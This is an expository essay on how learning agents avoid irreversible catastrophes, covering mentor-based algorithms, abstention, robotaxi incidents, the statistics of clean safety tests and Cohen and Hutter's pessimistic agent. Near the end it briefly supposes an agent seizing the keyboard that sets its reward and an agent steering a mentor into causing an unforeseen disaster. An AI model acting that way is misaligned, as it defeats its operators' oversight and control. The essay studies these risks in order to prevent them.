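Some theorists avoid the problem by comparing the agent only with the best possible performance from its current state, which is a less obvious way of assuming that mistakes can be repaired. An agent in Hell scores perfectly by that measure, because every action there is equally bad. Others give the agent knowledge in advance, such as a rover's safe starting area. A mentor supplies knowledge during the run, and Cohen and Hutter also use a mentor to keep an agent safe.

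### A product with no wealth behind it

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that meets a situation $x_t$ in each round $t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ rounds is the product of the payoffs, and its logarithm is a sum:

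$$\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

The Kelly rule also maximizes an expected sum of logarithms, in which each term is the log of the factor by which a bet multiplies the bankroll. A bettor can make up for an earlier loss because that factor can exceed 1, but the agent's factor is a probability and can't. After one round with a 10% risk, the agent's chance of getting through the whole run is at most 90%, however well it behaves afterward. The agent also has no stake that it could reduce, as a bettor can.

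The agent also never sees the factors. A bettor who loses a fifth of the bankroll can see the new balance, but an agent that takes a 10% risk of catastrophe and avoids it sees only that nothing happened. In this model, all the agent's information comes from the mentor.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, not just the average per round, to approach zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question to approach zero, so that it eventually works almost alone. The total risk can be lower over a longer run because the agent knows $T$ in advance and can be more careful from the first round when $T$ is large.

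### Why a mentor is not enough

Plaut and colleagues first prove that these two aims conflict in general. If the fraction of the time that an agent asks its mentor for help approaches zero, then on some problems its regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe where the mentor never would.

The proof represents situations as random points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, while the other is safe at the edges but becomes slightly risky toward the middle. A separate coin toss for each section decides which action is the perfectly safe one, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the next.

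Suppose there are 2,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 1,000 sections, where about half a million rounds fall. It can only guess in those rounds, so it is wrong in about 250,000 of them. If the risk rises by at most one unit per unit of distance, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 8,000. The agent's chance of surviving all 250,000 rounds is then about $e^{-31}$, less than one in a trillion.

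The number of sections matters. With a million, each would be so narrow that the risk could hardly rise before it had to fall again, and an agent that was wrong in every round would still survive at least 61% of the time. For long runs, the proof therefore uses more sections than the agent has questions but far fewer than there are rounds.

The mentor's rule in the proof has no pattern, but most human expertise has some, so this result doesn't show that real problems are hopeless. For example, if a doctor treats every spot above a certain size, a few well-placed questions would locate that cutoff closely.

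### When to ask

The positive result needs two main assumptions. The first is that the mentor's rule belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn in ordinary problems without catastrophes. (For some families, the situations must also not cluster too tightly.) The second is what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If $\pi(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then for any other situation $x'$

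$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\bigr|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

This means that advice given in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, and the possible error grows in proportion to the distance between the two. The paper's example is a spot on an X-ray, where advice about a 3.0 mm spot should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm one. The agent doesn't have to know $L$, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from those it has already asked about.

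The algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules, each with a weight. In each round it does the following:

1. With a small probability, it asks the mentor regardless of the situation and lowers the weight of every rule that would have given a different answer.
2. Otherwise it picks a rule at random, favoring those with high weights, and looks up the action that rule recommends.
3. It then finds the most similar situation in which the mentor recommended that same action. If even this one is too far away, the agent asks. If it is close enough, the agent acts.

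The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the risk of each mistake. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes in a one-dimensional problem with a million rounds, and each carries a risk of at most about 1 in 10,000. Together they add about 1% to the mentor's risk. The agent asks roughly 100,000 questions, or one every ten rounds. Over a billion rounds, the added risk falls to 0.1%, and the agent asks a question in about 3% of rounds.

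An agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing, so the 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where their actions have lasting effects. It compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when both start from the same place and then act separately, so the agent's shortfall includes all the reward it misses after falling into Hell. Plaut and colleagues prove that the average shortfall per round and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help both approach zero.

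The proof relies on the algorithm receiving no information about payoffs. The algorithm therefore behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, so the guarantee holds simultaneously for every definition that satisfies local generalization. An agent can satisfy the guarantee under all of them only by staying close to what the mentor would do, which also gives it nearly the same rewards as the mentor.

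### Learning with nobody to ask

A company that deploys a million agents may not be able to give each one a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) therefore removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar conditions. In each round it sees a situation $x$ and either commits (follows that policy) or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and teaches the agent nothing. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount.

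The distance $\lVert x\rVert$ from a central point measures how unfamiliar a situation is. At the center, committing earns a positive reward. The reward can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so harm can grow without limit but cannot appear suddenly next to a safe case. Regret is now the reward lost compared with an agent that always knows whether to commit.

Liaw and Plaut's first theorem is that an agent that always commits in the first round, as a standard algorithm does when it tries every option once, can have infinite expected regret. For the proof, let the reward for committing be $1-L\lVert x\rVert$, and let situations come from a distribution whose average distance is infinite. (For example, the distance is 2 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time, 8 an eighth of the time and so on, and each case adds 1 to the average.) Since the agent could have abstained and earned 0,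 its expected regret from the first round alone is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[0-(1-L\lVert x\rVert)\bigr]=L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert-1=\infty.$$

A gambler can safely try every slot machine once because the price of a pull is fixed in advance. When losses have no floor, waiting a hundred rounds before the first blind attempt doesn't help, and neither does making the attempt with only 1% probability, because 1% of an infinite loss is still infinite.

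The second theorem shows that caution has limits too. Suppose every situation lies at distance $T$, the number of rounds, and that one of two worlds is real, each with probability one half. In the good world committing always earns 1, and in the bad world it earns $1-LT$. Until the agent commits for the first time it sees only zeros, so its probability $p$ of ever committing is the same in both worlds. If it commits, it loses at least $LT-1$ in the bad world. If it never does, it misses $T$ in the good one. Averaged over the two worlds, its expected regret is at least

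$$p\,\frac{LT-1}{2}+(1-p)\,\frac{T}{2}\;\ge\;\min\Bigl(\frac{LT-1}{2},\,\frac{T}{2}\Bigr),$$

because a weighted average is never below the smaller of its two terms. The right-hand side grows in proportion to $T$, so the average regret per round never approaches zero. With $L=1$ and 1,000 rounds, the agent must expect to lose about 500 units whatever it does. This is close to the problem of the two buttons, although abstaining at least keeps the agent out of Hell.

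Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm uses a trusted region around the center. Its radius is the natural logarithm of $T$, which is 6.9 for a thousand rounds and 13.8 for a million. Outside the region the agent always abstains. Inside, it divides the space into small cells of width $w$ and commits in each cell until the evidence shows that committing there is harmful. It stops for good in a cell when

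$$\hat\mu+\gamma+L\sqrt{n}\,w<0,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average reward so far in that cell, $\gamma$ is a margin for noise that shrinks with more attempts, and the last term is the most the reward can vary within a cell in $n$ dimensions.

Within the region, the agent commits even in cells it has never tried, because the loss from a mistake there is limited. With $L=1$ and a million rounds, the worst single mistake loses about 14 units, while each good round can earn up to 1. The length of the run works much like a bankroll, since an agent with more rounds ahead can make up for a bigger loss and may explore farther out.

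Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any given loss in the model stops being catastrophic if the run is long enough. This is the model's main weakness as an account of catastrophe. Losses have no floor, but the model counts them in the same units as gains, so a billion good rounds can outweigh a death. The 2024 model doesn't allow this because it uses a product of probabilities, which can never rise after it falls.

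### The simulations

Liaw and Plaut tested their algorithm on one-dimensional problems with up to 500,000 rounds, running each setup ten times. They compared it with always committing, always abstaining, and a standard learning algorithm that ignores unfamiliarity. They drew situations from either a normal distribution, which rarely produces extreme values, or a Cauchy distribution, which often does. The reward for committing was either 1 everywhere or $1-|x|$.

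Both learning algorithms did well when committing was always worth 1, and again when the reward was $1-|x|$ and situations were normally distributed. The farthest of 500,000 such situations is typically about 11 units from the center, so even a reckless attempt loses little. With the Cauchy distribution, the farthest is typically several hundred thousand units away, and committing there once can cancel the rewards of hundreds of thousands of good rounds. The standard algorithm did very badly here, while the cautious one learned where to commit.

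When committing was always worth 1, the cautious agent gave up about 5% of the possible reward, because about 5% of Cauchy situations fall outside the trusted region in a run of 500,000 rounds. These tests mainly illustrate the theorem, since the simulated rewards satisfy its assumptions exactly and the agent knew how fast rewards could change. Liaw and Plaut found no other risk-sensitive algorithm that they could fairly compare with theirs.

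### The cost of many dimensions

Both approaches require the agent to have learned about a situation close to its present one. How much it must learn depends on how many independent features, or dimensions, describe a situation. If "close" means within the same cell of width 0.1, a line of length 1 has 10 cells, a square with sides of length 1 has 100, and a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 has 10 billion. Learning about one cell leaves nearly all the others unknown.

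In the 2024 paper's guarantee, as the number of rounds $T$ grows, the added risk of catastrophe shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. The table applies these formulas to a million rounds. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so the values are useful mainly for comparing rows.

| Dimensions | Cells of width 0.1 | Added risk of catastrophe | Share of rounds with a question |
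|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 6% | 25% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 28% | 53% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 52% | 72% |

With ten dimensions, the agent would need about $10^{42}$ rounds to reach the figures in the first row.

Liaw and Plaut's bound on total regret is roughly

$$T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,\bar\nu(\ln T),$$

where $\bar\nu(\ln T)$ is the share of situations outside the trusted region. An agent that always abstains has a regret of at most $T$. If we set the constants to 1 and ignore the second term, the bound improves on that only after about 24 million rounds in one dimension and about $10^{390}$ in ten. An algorithm can do much better than its guarantee, as this one did in the simulations, but the guarantee says almost nothing about an agent that sees the world through a camera with millions of pixels.

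The problem may have far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. The danger of a spot on an X-ray might depend mainly on its size, density and location, so an agent that compared spots on those features would face a three-dimensional problem. But somebody has to find the right features, and the wrong ones make dangerous situations look familiar, as when a destructive delete command differs from a harmless one by a single word.

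### When stopping is not safe

Liaw and Plaut's theorem assumes that abstaining earns 0 in every situation. This is true for a gambler, whose cash is worth the same after a skipped bet as before. Some AI agents have a similar option, like the GPT-6.2 Astra businesses that had the smallest losses in MMM-Bench by selling nothing. A car in traffic has no such option, because doing nothing can cause a crash.

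On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

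Some of the cars stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo, which had about 1,000 cars in the city, suspended service that evening, and that tow trucks spent hours removing cars. It also quotes a report of Waymos blocking emergency vehicles, and warns that hundreds of stalled cars could lead to deaths after an earthquake or during a fire.

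Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage. For any single car, waiting may have been better than driving into an intersection it was unsure about, because a traffic jam does less harm than a collision. But the harm from waiting grew with the number of cars that waited. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, a problem that is hard to solve if the company treats each car as independent. The theorem covers a single agent and assigns abstaining a value of zero, which leaves out such effects.

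The outage wasn't the only such case. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, told developers in a letter that it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers. According to the letter, some cars blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, and others drove straight into active emergency scenes. A rule to stop more often would fix only the second problem, where cars kept going when they should have stopped.

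If abstaining can also do unlimited harm, the agent is back to choosing between two buttons. Suppose we modify the second theorem so that abstaining also causes a loss of $LT$ in one of the two worlds, and committing causes the same loss in the other. An agent that can't tell which world it is in then risks losing $LT$ in the first round whatever it does.

Designers can respond by building a better default action. During the outage, Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park, which does much less harm than standing in an intersection. But a car already in an intersection has to drive to the curb first, which takes some of the same skill it was unsure of. It is often better to abstain earlier. A surgical robot can decline an operation at little risk before the first cut, but stopping halfway may kill the patient. An agent therefore needs to foresee, while it can still refuse,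 that it may later reach a situation it can't handle.

### Busy and mistaken mentors

The outage also exposed a gap in the theory of asking for help. Plaut and colleagues count how many questions an agent asks, but in their model the mentor always answers before the agent has to act. Remote workers serve a whole fleet of cars, which tend to need help at the same time, so some answers may come too late.

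Suppose the workers can answer 40 requests a minute. If each of 1,000 cars requests help once an hour, about 17 requests arrive per minute and nobody waits long. Now suppose an outage makes every car request help after ten minutes of driving. The cars would send 100 requests a minute if they never had to wait, so a queue builds up until about 600 cars are standing still, each waiting 15 minutes for an answer. In this invented example, a sixfold increase in requests stops most of the fleet, even though the normal workload uses less than half of the workers' time. Insurers have the same difficulty when one fault affects thousands of customers.

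Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the checks the company had added as a precaution.

Even without a queue, helping the agent can take a lot of human time. The agent can ask more questions in total even as it asks in a smaller share of rounds. In the one-dimensional example, it asks about 100,000 questions in its first million rounds and about 32 million in a billion. At ten seconds each, answering the 32 million would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work. The amount of help that real driverless cars need is not public. Markey (2026), a US senator, asked seven companies how often their remote workers step in, and all of them refused to say. Markey also found that the workers' qualifications and the companies' limits on connection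 delays varied widely, but accepted that remote help may be an important safeguard.

Mentors also make mistakes. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, reports that six vehicles passed the bus, including one that had been following the Waymo, and that nobody crashed. Stopping and requesting help was correct, and the car might have stayed where it was without the worker's answer.

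The guarantee in the 2024 paper does not protect against this, because regret measures the agent's performance against the mentor's. If a mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 99.99% in each round, the chance of getting through 10,000 rounds is 37%. An agent with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the system.

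Their algorithm could also spread a mentor's mistake. It stores each answer and reuses it in similar situations, so one wrong answer about a school bus could lead the agent to pass other buses without asking. The theorem assumes that the mentor follows a fixed rule, so it doesn't cover a one-time slip that a tired person would correct on a second look. Asking two people would catch many such slips but take twice as much mentor time. It would help much less in a situation new to both of them, where they might make the same wrong guess.

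## A pessimistic agent and events without precedent

A mentor's advice comes from experience, but the worst catastrophes that people fear from AI have never happened, so nobody can study what leads up to one. People can count the times that nothing went wrong, but that count is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an AI agent completes 10,000 tasks without a catastrophe. If every task independently carries the same risk $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a guide to small medical trials, finds the largest risk that $n$ safe trials leave plausible by setting this chance to 5%:

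$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 10,000 tasks, the upper bound is 0.03% per task. Drug regulators use the same "rule of 3" when a side effect never appears in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

A risk of 0.03% per task means a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 10,000 tasks, because the bound is defined as the risk at which any 10,000 tasks in a row go well only 5% of the time. The real risk may be far lower. Someone who initially thought every value of $p$ equally likely would, after 10,000 tasks without a catastrophe, put the chance of one in the next 10,000 at about 50%.

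| Safe tasks so far | Upper bound on the risk per task | Chance of a catastrophe in the next 10,000 tasks, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3% |

Even these figures hold only if future tasks resemble past ones. Suppose 1% of the next 10,000 tasks are of a new kind, each with a 10% risk of catastrophe. The average risk is then 0.1% per task, more than three times the bound, and a catastrophe is almost certain.

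The trials must also be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that they are not. If each test largely repeats the one before, 10,000 passes give little more evidence than one. A very long run without failures fits that suspicion well, so further passes can eventually lower a cautious assessor's confidence that the software is reliable. This doesn't happen if the assessor thinks the software might have no faults, because the run supports that possibility too.

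Aviation has a partial answer. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights before certification, while Airbus A320s had made more than 62 million flights in service. At first, regulators need confidence only in the next six months of a small fleet. Those flights then become evidence for the following six months. The argument also relies on how engineers built and checked the software, which is used to estimate the probability that it has no faults. If that probability is 90%, the chance that the software never fails is at least 90%, however many flights there are. Such an estimate is much harder to defend for a large neural network, because engineers train its behavior instead of writing it out.

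### Clean results in AI safety tests

AI developers often test whether a model can complete a dangerous task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-step task where testers start the agent ten times at each step and it fails every time. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make in the real world with testers still 97.5% confident that its chance of success is at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that no step is easier in the real world than in the test, which testers can't check from the test alone.

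Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that clean results are evidence about common harms. Suppose a model gives 520 harmless answers. The odds that it misbehaves once in 100 prompts rather than once in 200 fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it misbehaves once in 1,000 rather than once in 2,000 fall by only 23%. For rare harms, a better attack helps more than a longer test. If an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding on an unsafe model and a 10% chance on a safe one, a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. But to estimate those percentages, testers need some models already known to be unsafe, much as insurers need records of past losses.

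Published results may not even include the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0%, without the number of trials or a rounding rule, doesn't establish that the count was exactly zero.

### Why survival looks like safety

A gambler who stays solvent can learn about the odds from a lost bet, but an agent whose first loss is fatal learns nothing from it. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies this problem in AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. The paper defines death as receiving no further observations. If an environment's probabilities for the next observation add up to 99%, the missing 1% is the chance of death.

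Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in one where each step has a 1% chance of killing it, and the two worlds otherwise look the same. After it survives $t$ steps, the odds of the risky world have fallen from 1 to $0.99^t$. After 500 steps, the agent gives the risky world a probability of only 0.65%, but if it is in that world, the next step still has a 1% chance of killing it.

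The agent's reasoning is correct. If a large group of agents were split evenly between the two worlds, about 99.3% of those still alive after 500 steps would be in the safe one. But an agent in the risky world can never receive the evidence that would correct its belief, because that evidence is its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's belief in a risky world never rises relative to its belief in the safe twin. AIXI's estimate of its chance of death goes to zero along the path it takes, whatever the true chance is. People who watch many agents can avoid this bias by counting the ones that fail, unless the catastrophe would kill the observers too.

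Only risks that the agent takes and survives have this effect. If one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff, an agent that never jumps gets no evidence about jumping, so it keeps believing that a jump might kill it.

Martin and colleagues also find that the agent's attitude to death depends on the range of rewards its designers choose. Death ends all rewards, so it counts as zero. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, death becomes the best outcome, and an agent that understands its environment will seek it. The subtraction would make no difference to an agent that could not die.

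### Learning fear from past catastrophes

An agent that survives a catastrophe can learn from it, but may later forget what it learned. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied agents that kept repeating disasters they had learned to avoid. As such an agent improves, disasters become rare in the data it learns from, and its neural network forgets them. They compare this to a self-driving car that must periodically hit a few pedestrians to remember to avoid them.

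Their remedy is a second network, the fear model. After each catastrophe, the program stores the last few states before it as examples of danger and the earlier states as examples of safety. The fear model learns to estimate the probability $F(s)$ that a state $s$ leads to catastrophe within a few steps, and the agent subtracts $\lambda F(s)$ from the value of entering $s$. The program keeps every example of danger, so the fear model continues to train on them.

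This caution reduces the average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely goes near danger. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in dangerous states, an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=1\%$, the reduction is at most 0.005. On two simple control problems, the agents learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely. In the Atari game Asteroids, they lost fewer lives and scored higher.

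Before the first catastrophe, though, the fear model has no examples of danger. The method prevents repeat catastrophes, so it is useful in a game with many lives.

### Traps that no agent can learn to avoid

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a broad set of starting beliefs, called a prior, generally can't make up for the missing examples. Kosoy calls an action that does irreversible long-term damage a trap. A prior is learnable if some algorithm's expected shortfall, compared with an agent that knows the true environment, goes to zero as the distant future gets more weight.

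Suppose the agent with the two buttons is 90% sure that the first is the good one. It should press the first, but however patient it is, it still has a 10% chance of losing everything the other button would have earned. A prior that contains such a trap, with no safe way to detect it, is therefore unlearnable.

The agent can still aim for the highest expected reward given its prior, but finding the policy that achieves this is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

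Some priors with traps are learnable. For example, if each button has a label describing what it does, the agent can read the labels before pressing any. Kosoy proposes that the agent start with actions known to be safe and use what it learns from them to find more safe actions, much as the rover extended its safe area. However, checking whether a given prior is learnable is NP-hard. Kosoy's rule of thumb is to be optimistic where resolving uncertainty risks little and pessimistic where it risks a lot. By that rule, an agent should be pessimistic about actions that might be traps, but UCB1 gives a bonus to any action it has rarely tried.

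### How the pessimistic agent chooses

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine pessimism with a mentor. Their agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far. At each step it does the following:

1. It updates the weight of each world-model according to how well that model predicted what happened.
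2. It takes the models in order of weight, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds a fixed number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. It ignores the rest.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. It prefers the policy for which this worst case is best.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behavior at random, according to their weights, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

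If $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models from step 2 and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected reward of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$, the choice in step 3 is

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta}V_\nu^\pi.$$

Suppose a coding agent needs to free up storage. It can compress old logs or delete a volume that looks unused. It has three world-models, and rewards range from 0 to 1.

| World-model | Weight | Reward for compressing logs | Reward for deleting the volume |
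|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the volume | 70% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| One minor report uses it | 25% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| It holds the only copy of the customer data | 5% | 0.6 | 0 |

An agent that maximized its average reward would delete the volume, because deleting earns 0.81 on average and compressing earns 0.58. With $\beta=0.9$, the pessimistic agent would delete it too. The first two models have a total weight of 95%, so the agent ignores the third, and the worst-case reward is 0.7 for deleting and 0.5 for compressing. With $\beta=0.96$, it has to include the third model, which lowers the worst-case reward for deleting to 0, so it compresses the logs.

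The agent may also defer to the mentor. Suppose it expects the mentor to delete such volumes, and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If the agent draws the first model, the mentor's reward of 0.9 is 0.4 above the agent's own worst case, so the agent defers with probability 20%. The probability is 10% for the second model and zero for the third. Overall, the agent defers about one time in six.

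If the mentor then deletes the volume and the customer data remains intact, the third model was wrong and its weight falls to zero. The mentor's action sets a precedent, so if the remaining models treat similar volumes alike, the agent will delete the next one itself.

### The guarantee for unprecedented events

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened. Imagine a doomsday twin of the true world, which is identical except that every reward is zero forever once $E$ happens. Let $w_E$ be the weight that the agent gives this twin at the start. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

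$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

The proof relies on the twin and the true world making the same predictions until $E$ happens, which keeps their weights in a fixed proportion until then. The chance that the true world's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. So if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the twin almost certainly stays among the models the agent considers. Causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers. It keeps believing that $E$ might be disastrous, for the same reason that AIXI keeps believing in the cliff.

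The required $\beta$ can be very close to 1. If the twin starts with a weight of one in a million, keeping the agent's chance of causing $E$ to 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. Letting the mentor choose every action at first lowers the required $\beta$, because the twin gains weight along with the true world.

Designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. But the theorem has several conditions:

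- The true world must be among the agent's world-models.
- A program must be able to tell from the agent's history and its next action whether $E$ is happening, within set limits on time and memory.
- The mentor must avoid $E$, since the theorem doesn't cover events that the mentor causes.

The second condition excludes some harms. If the agent cannot tell from its observations whether other copies of a database exist, "deletes the only copy" is not an event in the theorem's sense, although "deletes a database without having seen a backup" is. The theorem also covers only events that happen at the moment of the action. In a forum post about the agent, Cohen notes that "takes an action that will probably lead to $E$" is also an event, but may be too hard to compute (michaelcohen, 2020).

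A second pair of results concerns performance. If the mentor's true policy is also among the agent's mentor-models, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers falls to zero. Neither result bounds how long this takes, whereas Plaut and colleagues give rates for the agents described earlier. The comparison also starts from the agent's current state, so an agent already in Hell could still do as well as the mentor would from there. Only the safety theorem makes it unlikely that the agent ends up in Hell.

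### New benefits and the problem of precedent

The theorem applies to any unprecedented event, good or bad. There is a world-model in which the first use of a new drug combination leads to disaster, just as there is one for the first release of a dangerous virus. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid releasing the virus may also leave it to its mentor to try the drug combination.

Cohen and Hutter reply that people overlook many patterns in their surroundings that are at least 99% likely to be real, and that a 99% pessimistic agent could use them. They prove that the agent can beat its mentor in a simple case. The mentor chooses heads or tails at random, heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. But the mentor had already tried both options, so the example supports the claim that the agent can make better use of familiar actions, not that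 it can discover new ones. Cohen concedes in the forum post that the agent may not be very useful if it is pessimistic enough for people to be confident it is safe. Rohin Shah, commenting under the post, makes a similar point about any method that doesn't use human values to distinguish good changes from bad. He says it may be impossible to make such a method both safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and useful enough to replace other AI.

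Whether an action is unprecedented depends on how it is described. An agent that has sent thousands of emails has never sent one with exactly these words at exactly this minute. Every action is new under some description, and each simple enough description has its own doomsday twin, a model that matches the true world until an action first fits that description and then predicts catastrophe. Most of the absurd twins have too little weight to affect the agent's decisions. If each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its weight, a twin that takes 20 more bits than the true world starts with about a millionth of the true world's weight.

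But a complicated catastrophe may take more bits to describe than a silly superstition. *Safety cases for pessimism*, a later post by Cohen, gives the example of a God who hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. An agent with $\beta$ high enough to take the catastrophe seriously would also have to consider every simpler superstition that its experience hasn't ruled out. The mentor can refute this one by taking a ferry on a Tuesday, but there are endlessly many others.

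Cohen argues that avoiding some important dangers takes much less pessimism. Suppose an agent has two theories: its reward depends either on whether the operators are satisfied or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that believed only the second theory might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considers both would expect seizing it to anger the operators and bring little reward, so it would keep working for their approval. The agent holds back because of a plausible model with a large weight, so $\beta$ doesn't have to be extreme. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and ask for more rigor before anyone relies on it.

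The coin example also shows a gap in the protection. Suppose $E$ is the moment when an outside observer becomes 99% sure that the tosses aren't fair. $E$ would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but with the agent involved it is certain to happen eventually, whatever $\beta$ is. A very pessimistic agent is unlikely to make the decisive choice itself, so the mentor will usually make it, by choosing heads when the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to 99%. In a more serious setting, an agent could create a situation in which a mentor's ordinary action causes a disaster the mentor doesn't foresee.

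### Versions that could run on a computer

Nobody can run the full agent, because it would have to weigh an enormous number of world-models and compare every policy in each. Cohen and Hutter say it is practical only with a very simple set of models.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes a test of a related agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to its mentor. The test took place in a simulated grid with walls, rewards and traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. The test was easy for Mentee because its mentor knew about every danger in advance.

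*Safety cases for pessimism* proposes a version that developers could train with ordinary machine learning. One network, the adversary, learns a world-model that minimizes the agent's reward while fitting past data almost as well as the best available model. The allowed gap in fit plays the role of $\beta$. The agent trains inside this world-model, so it encounters the penalties for new actions there before it acts in the real world. The post offers arguments for the design but no experiments. *Learning to be cautious* pursues a similar aim with agents that learn when an unfamiliar situation calls for caution, without task-specific safety information.

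If the adversary can find a plausible disaster behind every action, the agent cannot act. Cohen calls this a graceful failure compared with a catastrophe, which is true where doing nothing is safe. To make such paralysis less likely, Cohen suggests limiting the pessimism to certain questions, such as whether the agent is lying. The agent could then act freely where those questions don't arise. But people would have to choose the questions, and the agent would no longer be especially careful about dangers they hadn't thought to include.
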